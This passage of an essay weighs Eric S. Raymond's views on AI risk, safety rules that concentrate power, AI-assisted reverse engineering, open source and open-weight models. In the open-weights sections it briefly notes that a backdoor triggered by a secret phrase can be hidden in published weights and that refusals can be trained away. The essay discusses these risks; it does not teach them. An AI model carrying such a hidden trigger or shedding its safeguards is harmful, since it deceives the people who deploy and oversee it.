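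Raymond sometimes takes a possible disaster seriously without numbers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he warned on LessWrong that the loss of wheat exports could cause famine. He said he could not quantify the risk, but analysts he trusted thought it serious, and he found it hard to think of a plausible scenario in which so much wheat disappeared and nobody starved. Many people who fear AI reason much the same way, since they cannot think of a plausible scenario in which a superhuman machine with the wrong goals leaves us alone.

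The comparison is limited, because famines have happened many times and people can count wheat. Raymond's warning also shows how easily an inaccurate number can enter an argument of this kind. He had said that sanctions on Russian phosphate would remove 40 percent of the normal feedstock for fertilizer. A commenter found that Russia produced about 6 percent of the world's phosphate, and Raymond said he should have limited his figure to exported fertilizer.

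### Whether safety rules must concentrate power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) spells out an argument that Raymond makes in half a sentence. It distinguishes rules about how people use AI from rules about who may develop it. It argues that if AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the few organisations allowed to develop it will have enormous power over everyone else, and the public may never be able to undo this. The argument gets stronger the more dangerous AI turns out to be, so someone who believes Yudkowsky about what AI could do has more reason to worry about who would own it.

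How much power a rule concentrates depends on what it covers. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about restricting AI chips, which some people compare to controlling nuclear material. One reader objected that enriching uranium is an industrial process with no household use, whereas AI chips are optimised versions of things that billions of people own. Another feared that her husband would never again be able to buy a useful home computer. The reply was that a law can restrict only the optimised chips and leave a wide margin between them and the rest. Inspectors would then visit some factories and data centres instead of people's homes. But home computers keep improving, so officials would have to keep raising the limit or the law would eventually cover home computers too.

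Other proposals are much more modest. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, told Canadian MPs that there should probably be "some framework" for oversight, according to parliamentary proceedings published on openparliament.ca. He pointed out that a model able to help discover new drugs might also help somebody make a bioweapon.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a stronger plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading companies would have to assess risks and admit outside testers, and government could block training runs it considered too risky. Amodei also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has got the state to write rules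 in its favor. Anthropic could afford the paperwork more easily than a new competitor could. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and the wait would most hurt whichever company was ahead. The power to block training comes closest to what Raymond fears, though governments already have a similar power over new medicines without being totalitarian.

The American government has also influenced releases without any such law. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* (2026) discusses reports that OpenAI would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of business customers, at the Trump administration's request. Anthropic had already pulled its Fable model in response to the government. The post expresses concern that an increasingly authoritarian government will use this influence to shape how models describe the world. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026)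 complains that Washington now regards AI primarily as a national security asset to keep from its enemies. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which grew out of the Netscape project that Raymond advised.

*Model access for third parties* went further in 2026 and suggested that the current generation of leading models might be the last the public gets. That was too pessimistic, at least in the short run, since OpenAI released a new flagship in November. In the longer term, the post forecasts that companies will probably keep superhuman AI researchers to themselves until they have built superintelligence. If so, a handful of companies could gain immense power with or without a safety law.

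Some rules would even spread power. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* discusses making companies serve their internal models to competitors, which would leave them less to gain from racing ahead in secret. Under ordinary safety rules, regulators have to define dangerous capabilities, keep the definition up to date and catch violators. A sharing rule avoids much of that work, although regulators would have to stop companies from charging competitors absurd prices. It would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, which is what Dr. Good's critics complained about.

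### Whether rivalry defeats caution

Raymond and the person who answered him with GPT-4 were both talking about tests before release. ARC Evals, the group in that reply, later became METR, which now thinks testing should start earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while only its makers are using it. METR recommends that companies at least test for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely, and that they avoid developing models their safeguards cannot handle. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well, because it came out of OpenAI's own experiments and even a perfect test just before release would have missed it.

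Companies do sometimes hold back despite competition, so getting there first does not always take priority. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model before the public. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* says this gave early warning that the model sharply increased what people could do in cybersecurity, and proposes that other companies adopt the process. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

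Anthropic's six-week delay may not achieve much, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic is meanwhile continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not agreed to wait. Raymond's claim about rivalry therefore looks roughly right about the industry as a whole, though too strong if applied to every company.

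This creates a problem for his other comment. If companies won't test properly because their rivals won't wait, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them, but enforcing it takes the kind of authority he warns against. Raymond does not discuss this problem in either comment. His work on software suggests a different remedy, which is to let outsiders inspect the product instead of trusting either the company or the state.

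## Open source, AI models and programming with AI

Since the 1990s, Raymond has wanted outsiders to be able to inspect software, and he now expects that companies will be unable to stop them. In October 2026 he declared that "the end of software secrecy is almost upon us". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by software pioneer Eric S. Raymond*, presents this as Raymond declaring victory for open source after "a string of surprising incidents". The prediction makes most sense as a claim about AI, which has become good at working out what a program does without the source code.

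### Reading a program without its source code

Programmers write source code with names and comments that explain what each part is for. A compiler turns this into machine code and discards most of the explanation. Companies that keep their source code secret ship only the machine code. Reverse engineering means using that machine code to figure out how the program works.

Tools have done the mechanical part of reverse engineering for decades. A disassembler lists the processor's instructions, and a decompiler turns those into something resembling source code, but with meaningless names such as "sub_4010". Somebody still has to work out what the code means. If a function multiplies its input by 86,400, an experienced reader recognises the number of seconds in a day and guesses that the function converts days to seconds. The reader can check this by running it on 2, which should give 172,800.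 A large program may have tens of thousands of functions, many of which make sense only after the reader has understood others, so the work used to take experts a very long time.

An AI agent can do the same work in a loop. It runs the decompiler, guesses what a function does, names the function accordingly, and uses that name as a clue to the functions that call it. It can also write its own version of the function, run both versions on the same inputs, and revise its guess if the results differ. The agent can't recover the programmer's comments, because the machine code doesn't contain them, but it can write new ones.

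FOSS Force (2026) describes a small example. In 1986 Mark Russinovich, now at Microsoft, published a program for Apple computers in a magazine as raw machine code. Forty years later he gave the listing to a leading AI model, which reconstructed the logic, added labels and comments, and found a bug. One routine searched for a numbered line in the user's program but never checked the carry flag, a bit that here showed whether the search had succeeded. If the line didn't exist, the routine would continue as if it did.

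Russinovich wrote the program, so he could judge the explanation well. But the program was tiny by modern standards, and the magazine article may have been in the model's training data. A commercial program with tens of thousands of functions would be a much harder test.

Companies that sell such programs have depended on this work being hard, because the law gives them only limited protection. American trade-secret law generally allows people who bought a product honestly to take it apart and learn how it works. Copyright protects a company's code, but not the method it carries out. Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, but a company has to discover the breach before it can sue. The main protection was that writing a new program usually cost a competitor less than deciphering the old one. If an agent can decipher it over a weekend, companies lose most of that practical protection.

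### What companies can still hide

In *Software changed forever a few months ago*, O'Malley (2026) expects reverse engineering to change the technology people use. It can do so only where people have a copy of the program. Most of a web service's code runs on the company's servers, and the user's machine receives only the results and whatever runs in the browser. An agent can study the service from outside and build something that behaves similarly, but it has no machine code to decompile.

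This is a large exception to Raymond's prediction, covering most of the leading AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, but this does not reveal the original weights or how the company produced them. Easier reverse engineering also gives other software companies a new reason to move their valuable code onto servers, so secrecy may increase for rented services even if it ends for installed programs.

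Raymond's prediction is also only about secrecy, and open source involves more than access to the code. A customer who deciphers a program does not gain permission to publish an altered version, or a project leader who accepts corrections and releases them to everyone else, which was central to Raymond's explanation of why Linux worked. Bleasel (2026) similarly argues in *The value of open source* that because open-source code was always free to copy, its value had to come from elsewhere, including the community and the maintainers who had spent years on the problem.

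Some open-source developers still regard AI as a reason to close their code. In February 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, proposed making their tests private. A program's tests specify in detail what it should do, so an AI agent could use them to build a copy without reading the rest of the code. According to Bleasel, tldraw's founder later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. But the scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code in April.

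AI also weakens the licences that keep open code open. Some of these, including Stallman's, require anyone who distributes an altered version to share its source code on the same terms. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* describes a March 2026 case in which AI rewrote an open-source project and the new version was released under a different licence. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, confirmed that the same method could put any open code under any licence, or none. This threatens Stallman's aims more than Raymond's, since Raymond never thought it wrong to keep source code secret. AI can therefore help companies turn open code into closed products, as well as help the public examine the products companies sell.

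### Whether more readers make software safer

Raymond argued against secret source code on security grounds long before AI could read machine code. In an interview excerpted in *Eric Raymond* (Webster, 1999), he said that when source code is secret, "only the bad guys ever get to see bugs". He compared software with cryptography, where experts had concluded that nobody should consider a secret algorithm secure, because other experts had not had the chance to attack it.

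This was exaggerated, since a company's own staff see its bugs too, and honest researchers found faults in closed programs in the 1990s. AI makes it even less true, because customers can now ask an agent to look for faults in a program they have bought. But they usually can't repair a closed program, so everybody has to wait for the company while attackers read the same machine code. If the source is open, anyone who finds a fault can fix it and share the fix. FOSS Force concludes that open code that users can patch will become a core security requirement. That seems right for software whose maker is slow or has gone out of business, but less obvious where the maker issues good fixes within a day.

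Linus's law is Raymond's claim that if enough people look at a program, every bug will be easy for someone. AI can add reviewers at almost no cost, but copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so a thousand of them are not independent testers. Somebody also still has to decide which reports are right and which corrections to accept. Torvalds once told Raymond that finding a bug was the bigger challenge, but with AI the harder part may be checking the reports. Bleasel says a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting outside code contributions altogether, although he also thinks AI is speeding up maintainers' work.

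If that list keeps growing, people will still be able to read the code, but fewer projects will work like Raymond's bazaar. Fetchmail's best idea came from a user who sent in rough code, which a maintainer getting hundreds of plausible contributions a week from agents might never have read.

### Linus's law and open weights

Raymond formulated Linus's law for source code. The law applies much less clearly to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter.

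Suppose a medical program tells parents to give a child too much paracetamol. In source code, somebody can find the line that says 50 milligrams per kilogram, change it to 15, and show everyone exactly what changed. A language model that makes the same mistake has no such line. What it has learned about doses is usually spread over many of its billions of numbers, which nobody wrote, and mixed up with other things. Developers usually train the model further on correct answers, then test whether this has damaged anything else. Developers who have separately trained out different faults can't simply combine their corrections and expect both to work.

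Tamari (2026), in *Tim O'Reilly keynote*, reports a talk that helps explain the difference. O'Reilly, whose company published the first book edition of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, said open source works because people build the systems out of modules, so anyone can add or replace a part without breaking the whole, and not really because of its licences. He also said nobody yet knows what the "unit of sharing" is for AI. The closest thing to a module so far is a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a task. People share these sets, but other developers can't read one and see why it works.

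So only part of Linus's law applies to models with published weights. Many users will notice many faults, though this is also true of closed models with millions of users, but noticing a fault rarely leads to an obvious correction. Someone can even hide a fault in published weights on purpose, since a model trained to misbehave when given a secret phrase looks like any other collection of numbers.

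AI may eventually change this too. Takehi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network had been trained to do from its weights alone, and could write small game-playing networks from scratch. Finding one wrong dose in a model with a trillion weights is much harder than knowing roughly what a network is for. But until recently, machine code was also nearly unreadable for most people.

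Many open-weight models also come without the material that best corresponds to source code. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, Raymond's old organisation, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the training code and detailed information about the data, as well as the weights. Someone with only the weights can alter the model but cannot look up why it learned what it did.

Open weights do have advantages that don't depend on anyone reading them. Researchers can run tests that a company might forbid, look at what happens inside the model as it answers, and repeat the tests years later on the same version. A business can train the model for its own purposes without sending private data to a supplier, and can keep using the model if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable after pressure from the American government.

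These are mostly other people's arguments. In the comment discussed earlier, Raymond doubted that companies test their models properly. That supports outside testing more directly than open weights, because a company could give independent testers full access without letting everyone download the model. His distrust of central control is a better reason to want the weights published, because a company or government can revoke a tester's access.

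Secrets of OPM (2026), in *Free is good*, argues more broadly against the idea that AI is safest when a few companies keep it locked away. The newsletter points out that the internet runs on open standards and that Linux runs as much as 90 percent of public cloud infrastructure. This shows that the world can safely depend on technology that anyone can inspect. But people came to trust Linux partly because they could read and correct it, so its record is less relevant to model weights, which are harder to read and correct.

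It is also unclear who would gain most from open weights. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open source set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. Open weights could easily have the same result. Even at one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to pay a company with the necessary hardware to run it for them. They could at least choose between several companies, which they can't do when only one has the weights.

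### Misuse that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with downloaded copies, and users with modest skill can train away a model's refusals. This is the best argument against open weights, and Raymond's experience with software does not refute it. He thought frequent releases limited the harm from mistakes because the next version would soon replace a bad one. But a criminal who finds a bad version of a model useful will keep it. Buggy software also mostly hurts the people who run it, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people who never chose to use it.

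One response is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, so that the published model is less useful for attacking computers. This probably has a limited effect, since a model that can repair programs already has much of the ability needed to break into them. Somebody could also train the published model on the missing material.

Scott Alexander's essay on open weights describes a six-month gap between open and closed models, which suggests a better reply. Defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws six months before attackers can find them with open ones. This protects only people who install the fixes, and many hospitals and small businesses are slow to do so. It also depends on the gap, which a more open industry would presumably shorten.

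If defenders use that time well, the benefits of open weights may be worth the added risk of cyberattacks. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because defenders can't repair human bodies the way they repair software. Getting from the genome of the Covid-19 virus to the first vaccinations outside trials, in Britain, took about eleven months even with an enormous effort, nearly twice as long as the lead Alexander describes.
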